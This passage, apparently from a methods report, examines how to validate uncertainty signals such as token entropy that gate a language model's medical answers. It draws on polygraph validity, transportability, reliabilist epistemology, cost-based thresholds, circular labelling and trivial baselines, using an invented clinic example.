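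The fourth premise is the one people dispute. It requires knowledge of what the committee calls *construct validity*. A test has construct validity to the extent that its methods are defensible given the best theory and evidence about the mechanisms that connect its results to what it is supposed to detect, the outside factors that can alter those mechanisms, and the difficulties of measurement. For the polygraph, lying must cause a distinctive mental state, that state must cause particular bodily changes, the instrument must record those changes, and the scoring must distinguish them from everything else. The committee found this chain of claims weak. Fear and anxiety produce the same responses without any lie, and an honest person who expects to be disbelieved may react as a liar is supposed to. There were several theories of why the test should work, but nobody had investigated any of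 them in detail for polygraph testing.

An entropy gate needs a similar chain. Wrong answers must arise because the model has no firm basis for an answer, that lack must spread out the token probabilities, and nothing else may spread them as much. Farquhar and colleagues found that two of these links are weak. Token entropy also rises when the model can phrase an answer in several ways, and it may not rise when the model repeats a common misconception. An operator who writes the chain down can see what to test first. The committee valued theory partly because it identifies the most serious threats to a test and can show when more experiments are unlikely to reveal anything new.

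### How knowledge of causes lets a result carry over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, worked out mathematically when a result from one population holds in another. They call this *transportability*, and define it as a licence to transfer causal effects found in experiments to a new population where researchers can only observe. They draw a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and add a marker pointing at each variable whose behaviour may differ between the two populations. By leaving a variable unmarked, the person drawing the diagram claims that its mechanism is the same in both.

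In the invented example from earlier, a second clinic now wants to use the same gate. The diagram has four variables. An arrow runs from the kind of question (routine or about a rare condition) to how firm a basis the model has for its answer, and arrows run from there to whether the answer is correct and to its entropy. The clinics differ only in that patients at the second ask about rare conditions more often, so the diagram has only one marker, which points at the kind of question.

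Suppose the first clinic's figures break down as follows:

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Answers released | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 400 | 6,700 | 50 |
| Rare condition | 2,000 | 600 | 1,060 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,760 | 200 |

According to the diagram, the gate performs equally well at both clinics within each kind of question. The second clinic can therefore calculate its own selective risk without checking a single answer. Write P\*(z) for the share of its questions that are of kind z. From the first clinic's figures, take r(z), the share of such questions that get a released answer, and m(z), the share that get a released answer that is wrong. Then

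selective risk = Σ P\*(z) m(z) ÷ Σ P\*(z) r(z).

If half of the second clinic's questions are about rare conditions, the result is 5.9%, compared with 2.6% at the first clinic.

Suppose the patients at the two clinics ask the same questions, but the second clinic's staff use the label "rare" more freely. Its records look the same as before, with half the questions under that label. But the marker now belongs on the label instead of the kind of question, and the true selective risk is still 2.6%. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) contains a similar pair of examples. In the first, two populations differ in age, and adjusting for the measured difference is correct. In the second, the populations have the same ages but a measured trait depends on age differently, and adjusting for the measured difference is a mistake. Label counts can be the same in both of the clinic's situations, so telling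 them apart requires knowing how the staff assign the labels.

A marker may also relate to correctness, for example if patients at the second clinic ask about a treatment that the training data got wrong. The first clinic's figures then can't be used to judge how well the gate performs on these questions, and someone must check answers at the second clinic.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a test that settles, for any diagram of this kind, whether a causal effect carries over. A gate relies on a correlation rather than a treatment effect, but the same reasoning works for correlations. The diagram has to come from outside the data, and someone must be able to defend every missing marker. According to the fourth premise, nobody can do that for an unexplained signal. However, the clinics needed fairly little knowledge. They had to know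 which things differed between them and which did not, but they didn't have to understand the model's calculations.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine looks like a counterexample to the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Few people would say patients should have waited for an explanation.

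Theories have also misled doctors when trials would have corrected them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that this was wrong. A theory of how drugs act also supported treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone-marrow transplant, but this treatment harmed patients. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and retinol would prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial, people who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. A class of heart-rhythm drugs also led to bad outcomes despite having a plausible mechanism. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have some account of how they should work.

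When knowledge of causes is this patchy, the result of a careful trial can be better supported than the theory meant to explain it. Insisting on an explanation can then harm patients. If a hospital replaces an accurate test that doctors can't explain with a less accurate one that they can, it will miss diseases that the first test would have caught. If the clinic switched off its entropy gate for lack of an explanation, 1,000 wrong answers a day would reach patients instead of 200.

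This is a good argument against demanding an explanation in every case, but it supports less than it seems to. A drug trial assigns the treatment at random, so it shows that the drug causes the improvement, whereas a test of a signal shows only a correlation. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions. Doctors who treat patients older or sicker than those in the trial rely on their own judgement, with weaker evidence behind it. Medicine therefore supports trusting a good record within the conditions that produced it and marking clearly where those conditions end. Someone who does this doesn't need the fourth premise, because they don't apply the result outside those conditions. Aspirin also had the advantage that patients notice within hours if their pain has not gone, whereas a patient who reads a wrong medical answer may never find out.

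### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Reliabilism, a school of philosophy, gives general support to trusting processes that nobody understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In a standard example, people are justified in believing what they see, although most could not explain how vision works.

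Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called it *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. On this view, people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and they can recognise a reliable algorithm by *reliability indicators*, most of which do not require looking inside it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four original indicators:

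- verification and validation, which check that the program does what its designers intended and agrees with data
- robustness analysis, which checks that it still works when conditions vary
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, regroups the indicators into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy on test data; the algorithm's connection to established science, including the expertise of the people who built it; and scrutiny by the wider scientific community. Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than having scored well so far.

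One of Durán's examples shows why good performance is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and it reached an AUROC of 0.954. To check for overfitting, they trained it again with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still holds that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. The network's two categories have no connection to anything researchers know about crime, and good performance does not establish one.

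So the best-known defence of opaque algorithms does not accept a track record alone either. Durán requires some reason why an algorithm's inputs should bear on its outputs, which is close to construct validity, but does not require access to its inner workings. An unexplained signal could easily meet the first type of indicator, but meeting the second would be hard.

Durán allows an exception for systems with no theory behind them, provided that scientists test the outputs afterwards. If such a system proposed a drug for Covid-19, for example, researchers could believe that the drug works once it had passed clinical trials. Scorzato similarly observes that when people verify each suggestion independently, the checking makes the process reliable and the algorithm only makes it faster. A gate has this protection only for the answers it sends to an expert, since it releases the others so that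 nobody has to check them.

Critics have found several gaps in computational reliabilism. Grote and colleagues point out that two of its indicators, past implementations and expert knowledge, depend on settled standards, and AI often disrupts the standards of the fields it enters. For example, there may be no experts yet on whether average entropy reveals a wrong medical answer. Schmidt and Blatt object that the whole process has to be reliable, including the person who reads the output. If a robot's display read "door, 100%", a novice would take this as certain, but an engineer who knew the system's limits would not. Schmidt and Blatt add that the reliability required depends on what is morally at stake.

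Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, raise a different objection. They accept that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can see inside it, and so they think many calls for explanation are misplaced. But they argue that when an output leads to a decision about a person, such as whether a prisoner goes free, that person must be able to contest the decision and someone must be answerable for it. A track record over 10,000 prisoners does not give any one of them grounds to contest a decision. They propose building human procedures around the algorithm, which does not require anyone to explain it. The objection matters little when a gate delays a medical answer by an hour, but it matters a great deal when a text detector flags a student's essay, because the accusation falls on one person and the detector's average accuracy is no evidence about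 how that essay was written.

### Being reliable and having reason to think so

Two thought experiments test whether reliability is enough. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, and no evidence that he has one. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp. Without telling him, a surgeon has put a device in his head that senses the temperature and makes him believe the correct figure. Both men hold true beliefs from reliable processes, but many philosophers think neither is justified, because neither has any reason to trust those beliefs.

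The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of the reliabilists' replies. Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they approve or disapprove of, based on how those processes have performed. In his view, clairvoyance resembles processes on the disapproved list, so people call Norman's belief unjustified even after being told that his power is reliable. Jack Lyons instead added the condition that, to be justified, a belief that doesn't rest on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. The story suggests that Norman's power did not develop this way.

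Neither reply is much help to someone who has to approve a gate, but the examples do show that people need evidence of reliability, even if they don't show that people need an explanation. Norman has no record of how often his clairvoyance is right. If he had written down 200 such beliefs, checked them against the newspapers and found 198 correct, he would have a good reason to trust the next one, even without knowing how his clairvoyance worked. An operator who installs a gate that happens to work is in Norman's position unless the gate has a proper test record. Schmidt and Blatt likewise say that computational reliabilism must require responsible users to have reasons to think a system reliable. They expect most users to get those reasons from certifying bodies, since few people can test a system themselves.

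Even so, Norman could not infer from 198 successes about the President's whereabouts whether to trust a sudden belief about the President's health. Any belief belongs to many classes, the process that produced it may be reliable for only some of them, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them. Philosophers call this the generality problem. At the first clinic, the gate's detection rate is 80% over all questions, 87.5% over routine ones and 75% over those about rare conditions. Nobody has measured the rate for the narrower class of questions about rare conditions that patients ask in Portuguese. Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Stefan Buijsman to judge reliability over cases similar to the one in hand. But the operator then has to decide which similarities matter, such as topic, language or answer length, and someone who knows which of these affects the signal already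 has part of an explanation.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets a higher standard, under which users should trust an algorithm only if they can know that its outputs are correct. This means that the outputs would also be correct in similar situations, and for the right reasons. One of the paper's examples is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the two collections of images used to train it. Vandenburgh compares this to reading the right time from a stopped clock, because the answer may be correct but could easily have been wrong.

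That standard is too strict for most gates. The clinic needs to know that few enough of the released answers are wrong and that the gate is better than the alternatives, not that each answer is correct. But Vandenburgh's question about single outputs is a good one to ask about the gate: would it still have worked if the patients had been a little different?

### How far a record can replace an explanation

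Researchers can test a signal in many different conditions to judge whether it will work in new ones, even if they can't explain why it works. Suppose a signal would fail in one condition out of ten. If researchers tested it in 30 conditions picked at random, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A signal that has worked in 30 randomly chosen conditions will therefore probably work in most others.

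In practice, researchers test on the datasets and models that are easy to obtain, not on a random selection, and the easy ones tend to resemble one another. Thirty tests on English trivia questions are closer to one condition than to thirty. Some conditions also don't exist yet at the time of testing. Dragonflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects, and this works well enough for them to depend on it. But oil polarises light more strongly than water does, as Smart and colleagues recount, and dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Someone who knew that dragonflies were responding to polarised light could have predicted this problem, which their success at finding ponds could not have revealed.

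A record also counts for less when people are trying to defeat the signal. The polygraph committee worried that spies would learn ways to beat the test that no study had examined. Such opponents look for conditions the testers missed, so the calculation for randomly chosen conditions doesn't apply.

Another substitute for an explanation is to have experts review a random sample of released answers every day, so that new conditions enter the record as they arise. In the earlier example of a weakened signal, selective risk rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. If the clinic's experts checked 100 released answers a day, they would expect about 13 errors in five days at the old rate and 37 at the new one, a difference they would probably notice. In those five days, though, the gate would have released 2,000 more wrong answers than usual. Sampling detects a failure after it has begun, whereas an explanation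 may predict it. Whether 2,000 extra errors are tolerable depends on what patients do with the answers. Checking also requires that someone can find out the truth fairly soon. Agencies using the polygraph could not do this because they rarely learn which employees are spies.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Knowing what the link depends on can support the assumption that it still holds, but so can a wide enough range of tests or fresh checks in the new conditions.

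It's also risky to rely on an explanation that nobody has tested. Radical mastectomy had an explanation, and so did Halder and colleagues' slow-frequency EEG marker. Software meant to show why a neural network reached its output can also be wrong. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which leading methods of this kind gave conflicting results or could be deliberately fooled. A false explanation may do more harm than none if people stop testing because of it. The best evidence for an explanation is a successful prediction of something nobody had yet observed. The formula for image likelihood passed such a test with its prediction about faded pictures.

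### No explanation, a partial one, or a full mechanism

Without any explanation, an operator knows only how strong the correlation was and where it was measured. Any change, such as a new language, longer answers or a different group of users, could break the correlation. The operator doesn't know which change to worry about most, so they must either test each one or use the gate only in conditions already tested. The average token probability of a long answer is one such unexplained signal.

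Someone with a partial explanation knows at least one thing that the link depends on, and so can predict some of the failures. Durán discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals typically sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Anyone who knows this can foresee, without understanding anything else about the network, that using its scores to decide whom to send home would endanger patients with asthma. Knowing that forehead muscle activity affects BIS readings was a partial explanation of the same kind.

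A partial explanation of a signal helps testers decide what to test first, and sometimes gives a reason to rule out a use immediately. For example, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, so it should not be the only check on topics where misconceptions are common, however well it does on average. But a partial explanation can't show that a signal is safe everywhere else, because it leaves out dependencies that nobody has found yet.

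A full mechanism explains every step from the quality of the output to the value of the signal, so people can predict where the signal will hold. Kim and colleagues' explanation of why guidance magnitude reveals memorised images comes closest, though it assumes idealised predictions and does not cover the demand score for video models. A full mechanism can be short and easy to follow. Scorzato points out that no physicist could reproduce by hand the millions of operations in a large simulation. Physicists can still judge where to trust the simulation because they understand the few equations that determine all of those operations.

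## Stating the use, the errors and their costs

Before any test, an operator who plans to rely on a signal's test record should write down which conditions the record must cover, what the gate will do and the consequences of its mistakes. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 126 accuracy studies of medical tests, of which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to their aims. Without a standard fixed in advance, researchers can present almost any accuracy as useful.

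### The statement of use

For the invented clinic, the statement might look like this:

| Item | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version of the assistant, with its instructions and sampling settings |
| Inputs | Questions that adult patients type in English |
| Property | A physician would find no factual error in the answer |
| Entropy at or below the threshold | The patient gets the answer at once |
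| Entropy above the threshold | The patient gets no answer and has to book an appointment |
| Who bears a flag on a right answer | The patient, who waits and pays for a visit |
| Who bears the release of a wrong answer | The patient who acts on it, and the clinic if there is a claim |
| Expected base rate | 10% of answers wrong |

The property the signal is meant to detect needs the most careful definition. A correct answer can still be dangerous, such as an accurate lethal dose, so testing a gate for correctness doesn't show whether it blocks dangerous answers. The National Research Council's polygraph committee found that no agency using the test for security screening had a clear and stable standard for judging the answers. If employees are asked whether they have ever disclosed secrets, one who once mentioned something secret to a spouse may not know whether "no" is a lie, and then nobody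 can say whether the polygraph result was correct.

The entries on who bears each error matter because the people who choose a threshold often don't suffer from its errors. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. The harm from an error also depends on the use. The National Research Council points out that turning away an applicant usually does less harm than losing a trained scientist, and that an error is harder on a nuclear physicist than on a baggage screener, who can more easily find another job.

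A statement can also set how accurate the gate must be. Korevaar and colleagues describe a study of rules for deciding which children with sore throats need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 of these children have a bacterial infection, but doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60. The researchers wanted no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. Catching 85% of the infections would use about 30 prescriptions, leaving 10 for the 65 children without a bacterial infection. They therefore required each rule to catch at least 85% of infections and clear at least 85% of the other children, but no rule met both requirements.

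### Four things a signal can decide

The clinic could use the same entropy score in four ways.

The assistant could write several drafts, ordered by entropy, for a doctor who reads them all and picks one. A misleading score would then waste a few minutes of the doctor's time.

The system could show every answer and *add a warning* to those with high entropy. The patient would then decide what to do, but patients may take the absence of a warning as approval. The polygraph committee found that many officials similarly believed that anyone who passed the test was "cleared".

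It could *send* high-entropy answers to a stronger check, such as a nurse or a better model, and release the rest.

Or it could let the signal *block or release* answers alone, as in the statement above.

Medicine has similar categories. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* recommends that researchers state whether a new test will replace an existing one, come before it to decide who needs it (triage), or add to it. Triage corresponds to the clinic's third option, and a test that looks poor can still work for triage. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a test that catches 99.9% of sick patients but clears only 30% of healthy ones. Most healthy people get a false alarm, but 30% avoid further testing, and the test misses one sick patient in a thousand.

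The tolerance applies only to false alarms, because the nurse never sees a wrong answer with low entropy. Such an answer does as much harm as it would if the signal were used without a nurse.

### When flagging is worth its cost

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each error costs. Call the cost of flagging a good output C_fp and the cost of releasing a bad one C_miss, each measured against making the right decision. If an output has probability p of being bad, then releasing it costs p × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_fp. Flagging is cheaper when

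(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for classifiers in general and notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision.

Suppose that withholding a right answer costs $50, the price of an unnecessary appointment, and that releasing a wrong one costs $200. The clinic should withhold an answer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50 ÷ (50 + 200), or 20%. In the running example, 800 of the 2,240 flagged answers (36%) are wrong, so withholding them saves money on average. The gate's errors cost $112,000 a day (1,440 right answers withheld and 200 wrong ones released), compared with $200,000 if the clinic released everything.

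Now suppose the signal is unchanged, but the assistant answers only low-stakes questions and a wrong answer also costs $50. The rule gives 50%, and 36% falls short. The gate now costs $82,000 a day, compared with $50,000 for releasing everything, so the clinic would do better without the gate, or with a threshold that flags only the answers most likely to be wrong.

The rule needs the probability that an answer is wrong. Entropy isn't a probability, so the operator has to use labelled answers to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are wrong.

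It's also easy to write down costs that contradict each other. Elkan's example is the cost table that came with a widely used set of German credit data. The cost to the bank is listed as 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing one who would have repaid. But a refused customer brings the bank the same cash either way, so the two entries should be equal. One entry counts a missed profit as a cost, while another is measured from a different starting point. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it counted a nurse's time only when the flagged answer turned out to be right.

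An operator could derive a figure like $200 from malpractice claims, as Zellinger and Thomson (2025) do for errors in medical diagnosis in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They use an average payout of $500,000, and their other figures imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim. That comes to $333 per error, although they also give a rounder figure of about $1,000. The method is easy to copy, but it counts only what the hospital pays. An operator who uses it counts the harm to the other 1,499 patients as zero, though they may have suffered just as much as the one who sued.

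### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

A flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the clinic's gate, that is 80% ÷ 16%, or 5. Before any flag, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 5 to 9, which is the 36% probability found above.

The polygraph committee worked through the same calculation for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph screening, and tried two thresholds:

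| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first threshold, the test has the same detection and false-positive rates as the clinic's gate. But the odds that an employee is a spy start at 1 to 999, so failing the test, which multiplies them by 5, raises them only to 5 to 999. About 0.5% of the 1,606 people who fail are spies.

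The stricter threshold removes nearly all the false alarms, but eight of the ten spies still pass. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, though passing everybody would classify 99.9% correctly. A pass is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, because it lowers the chance only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000.

These figures would surprise anyone who knew the polygraph only from its validation studies, in which about half the people were typically guilty, according to the National Research Council. In such a group, 83% of those who failed at the first threshold would be lying. The committee found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy does. A gate for rare harms, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, can also raise many false alarms for each attack it catches, and a test set that is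 half attacks will hide this problem.

The committee advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should never be grounds for action against an employee. It compared this with medicine, where doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but those tests are either far more accurate than the polygraph or can be followed by a better test. Agencies have no better test to follow the polygraph, only slow and expensive investigation.

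The cost rule leads to much the same advice. Punishing everyone who fails at the first threshold would be justified only if missing a spy were at least 200 times as bad as punishing a loyal employee. Some people might accept that ratio for a spy who could do enormous damage. A much lower ratio would justify investigating everyone who fails, because an investigation harms a loyal employee less than losing a career does.

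The committee declined to put these costs into a formula. It saw no scientific basis for measuring staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on one scale, and reasonable people disagree about both. This is a fair objection to treating the result as precise, but the choice remains, because any threshold implies some relative weighting of the errors, even if nobody has written it down.

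Kramár and colleagues wrote down how much each kind of error mattered when they chose the threshold for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary requests and 5 to the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack counts for more than a single false alarm despite the smaller weight. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented figure), one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

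They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then changed it after seeing that the probes missed far too many. For the type of probe they selected, the new weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised false alarms on ordinary short requests from about 0.2% to 0.7%. Revising weights after seeing results is risky, because one can keep adjusting them until the results look good. They changed the weights once and published both sets of results, so readers can judge the effect.

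The base rate of errors can also change after the operator sets the threshold. Elkan proves a correction that holds if good and bad outputs each keep the same distribution of scores. If errors at the clinic double from 10% to 20% of answers, the starting odds of error rise from 1:9 to 1:4. An answer whose entropy used to mean a 10% chance of error now has a 20% chance. To keep withholding answers that have at least a 20% chance of error, the clinic must lower its entropy threshold.

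### Two thresholds with a check between them

So far the clinic has chosen between releasing an answer and withholding it. It can also check the answer first, and should do so when the answer is doubtful enough to justify the expense but not so likely to be wrong that the check is wasted. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives these two limits for doctors deciding whether to leave a patient untreated, order a test, or treat without testing.

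Suppose a check costs k for each answer, catches a share d of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the right ones. The three options have these expected costs:

- release: p × C_miss
- withhold: (1 − p) × C_fp
- check: k + p(1 − d) × C_miss + (1 − p)f × C_fp

Here C_fp is the cost of withholding a right answer, and k is counted separately. Setting the cost of checking equal to the cost of releasing gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of withholding gives the upper one:

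lower = (f × C_fp + k) ÷ (f × C_fp + d × C_miss)

upper = ((1 − f) × C_fp − k) ÷ ((1 − f) × C_fp + (1 − d) × C_miss)

These are the formulas in Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, with outputs in place of patients.

In the clinic's first set of costs, withholding a right answer costs $50 and releasing a wrong one costs $200. If a nurse's check costs $10, catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the lower threshold is 12.5 ÷ 182.5, or 7%, and the upper one is 37.5 ÷ 67.5, or 56%. The clinic should release answers with a less than 7% chance of being wrong, withhold those above 56% and send the rest to the nurse. If the check cost $20, the range would shrink to between 12% and 41%. At $34, both thresholds would reach 20%, the figure from the simpler rule, and no answers would be worth checking.

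The check is also what allows a weaker signal to be useful. Imagine a second signal that flags only 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Only 18% of its flagged answers are wrong. The table gives the clinic's daily costs if it treats all flagged answers alike:

| What the clinic does | With the entropy gate | With the weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | $200,000 | $200,000 |
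| Withholds flagged answers | $112,000 | $215,000 |
| Sends flagged answers to the nurse | $82,000 | $131,750 |
| Sends every answer to the nurse | $142,500 | $142,500 |

Withholding the answers that the weaker signal flags is worse than having no gate. Sending those answers to the nurse instead saves money, because a false alarm then usually costs $10 rather than $50. Most of the remaining cost is the $80,000 from the 400 wrong answers that the signal missed.

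However, checking everything costs only $10,750 more than using the weaker signal, and would be the better choice if errors cost more. Zellinger and Thomson found something similar with hard mathematics questions. They compared always using a large model with trying a small model first and turning to the large one only if the small one was unsure. Using the large model alone was usually better once an error cost more than about ten cents. The exception was a small model whose uncertainty was unusually informative. With that model, the two-step arrangement remained better up to $10,000 per error.

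Kramár and colleagues built a gate with two thresholds of this kind. It uses the probe's classification when the score is at either extreme and sends the requests in between to a full language model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) uses the upper limit to decide when to abstain. When a small model's confidence is very low, the system declines to answer without consulting the larger model, because the two models' confidence scores are often correlated and the larger model would probably have low confidence too.

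That correlation is a problem for the formulas, because Böttcher and Felder assume that, once we know whether a patient is ill, one test's result gives no information about the next. They acknowledge that real tests may break this assumption. A better model may do worse on the same questions as the first model. Its 90% and 5% figures would then describe answers in general and overstate its accuracy on the high-entropy answers it receives, so the operator should measure the check's performance on flagged answers.

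The calculations also assume that the clinic can check as many answers as it likes. *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) models rapid Covid-19 tests used to decide who should get a laboratory test when laboratories are short of capacity. In the model, a rapid test with few false positives let the laboratories find more cases. If the clinic's nurses can check only 1,000 of the flagged answers a day, each false alarm they check takes the place of an answer that might have been wrong. With those 1,000 picked at random, the nurses would see about 357 wrong answers using the entropy gate and about 182 using the weaker signal.

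## Checking that the signal measures quality and not something that accompanies it

The clinic's cost calculations assumed that the entropy gate flags 80% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Those rates come from a test on labelled answers, and a signal unrelated to correctness can score well on such a test. The signal may track an *artefact*, a feature of the test data, such as answer length, that makes it look informative when it is not. The labels may also depend on the signal, so that the two agree whether or not the answers are correct.

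An operator can check for these problems in five steps: getting labels that don't depend on the signal, comparing the signal with trivial baselines, matching on or adjusting for any baseline that does well, shuffling the labels, and reading the examples on which the signal and baseline disagree.

### Labels that do not depend on the signal

Philosophers have a standard example of a test that cannot fail, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000 and Barnett (2013) tells in full in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. Roxanne's only way of knowing how much fuel is in her car is its fuel gauge. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and decides the gauge is reliable.

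The gauge in the story works, but most philosophers agree that Roxanne has no better reason to trust it than when she started. A broken gauge could have produced the same perfect record. She needed a separate check that could show that the gauge was wrong, such as a dipstick.

There is less agreement on where Roxanne's reasoning goes wrong. Vogel and Stewart Cohen, who discussed the problem in 2002, used it as an objection to reliabilism. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) summarises their argument: if a reliable source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable, they can use that knowledge to establish its reliability, which seems too easy. Barnett places the mistake at the first step, because Roxanne had no reason to trust the gauge and so was never justified in believing that the tank was full. For someone validating a signal, Barnett's diagnosis is more useful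 because it also rules out labels from any other source that nobody has checked.

Barnett distinguishes Roxanne's procedure from asking a source whether it is reliable. On an island where knights answer every question correctly and knaves incorrectly, both will say they are knights. Asking a language model whether its answer is right has the same weakness. The reply may be a useful signal, but someone has to test it against labels from another source.

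Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often have a language model do the labelling. This can make the test circular, much as it would be if answers were labelled by their entropy and entropy were then tested against those labels. Suppose the clinic's own assistant grades the 10,000 answers instead of a physician. The gate releases errors that come from misconceptions in the assistant's training data, and the assistant grades these as correct. Say it accepts 150 of the 200 wrong answers that the gate released and grades everything else correctly. The clinic would then count only 850 wrong answers, 800 of them flagged, and report a detection rate of 94% instead of 80%. Selective risk would appear to be 0.6% instead of 2.6%.

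If the grader had instead missed 150 wrong answers at random, about 120 of them would have been flagged answers and 30 released ones. The clinic would then have counted about 680 flagged answers among the 850 wrong ones it found, giving the true rate of 80%. An operator measuring the detection rate can therefore tolerate some labelling mistakes, as long as they are no more common among released answers than among flagged ones.

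Switching to a different model as judge helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to judge answers from two older Llama models and one Mistral model, then repeated the judging with a Qwen model. The two judges agreed closely on two of the three tasks. On the third, which had long answers, the Qwen judge found fewer errors, but the comparison between detectors hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the test could not have revealed mistakes that both judges make. A judge that has a trusted reference answer is safer, because it only has to compare two texts.

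Even with a reference answer, a crude comparison can produce bad labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE-L, a common formula that scores how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. With P as the shared fraction of the answer's words and R as the shared fraction of the reference's words,

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

and researchers usually count an answer as wrong if F is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is two words long and a model gives an eight-word sentence containing both. Then P is 0.25, R is 1 and F is 0.4, so the answer counts as right. If the model writes the same sentence twice, F falls to 0.22 and the answer counts as wrong.

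The researchers tested this on real answers from a Mistral model by repeating sentences, which made the answers longer without changing their facts. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the measured AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. It also rose on the two other datasets, from 0.842 to 0.948 and from 0.843 to 0.919. Since only the length had changed, the increases came entirely from length.

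They also replaced the ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini. For the same model and questions, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and semantic entropy's fell from 0.836 to 0.729. To find out which labels were better, three people judged each of 200 answers. They agreed that about 40% of the answers ROUGE had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini had marked wrong. The researchers deliberately chose many answers on which the two labeling methods disagreed, so both methods are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

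### Comparing the signal with trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a score that anyone can compute without looking inside the model, such as the number of words in the answer. If the baseline does as well as the signal, the test gives no reason to think the signal measures anything more.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It tested 22 ways of detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the text given to the model contains both a correct answer and a false one. For these, the researchers built a baseline that compares the wording of the two answers, giving more weight to rare words. The baseline uses no information from the model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of general questions.

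The table compares this baseline with two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA, from 2023, reads a single layer of activations. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced, reads the differences between four layers.

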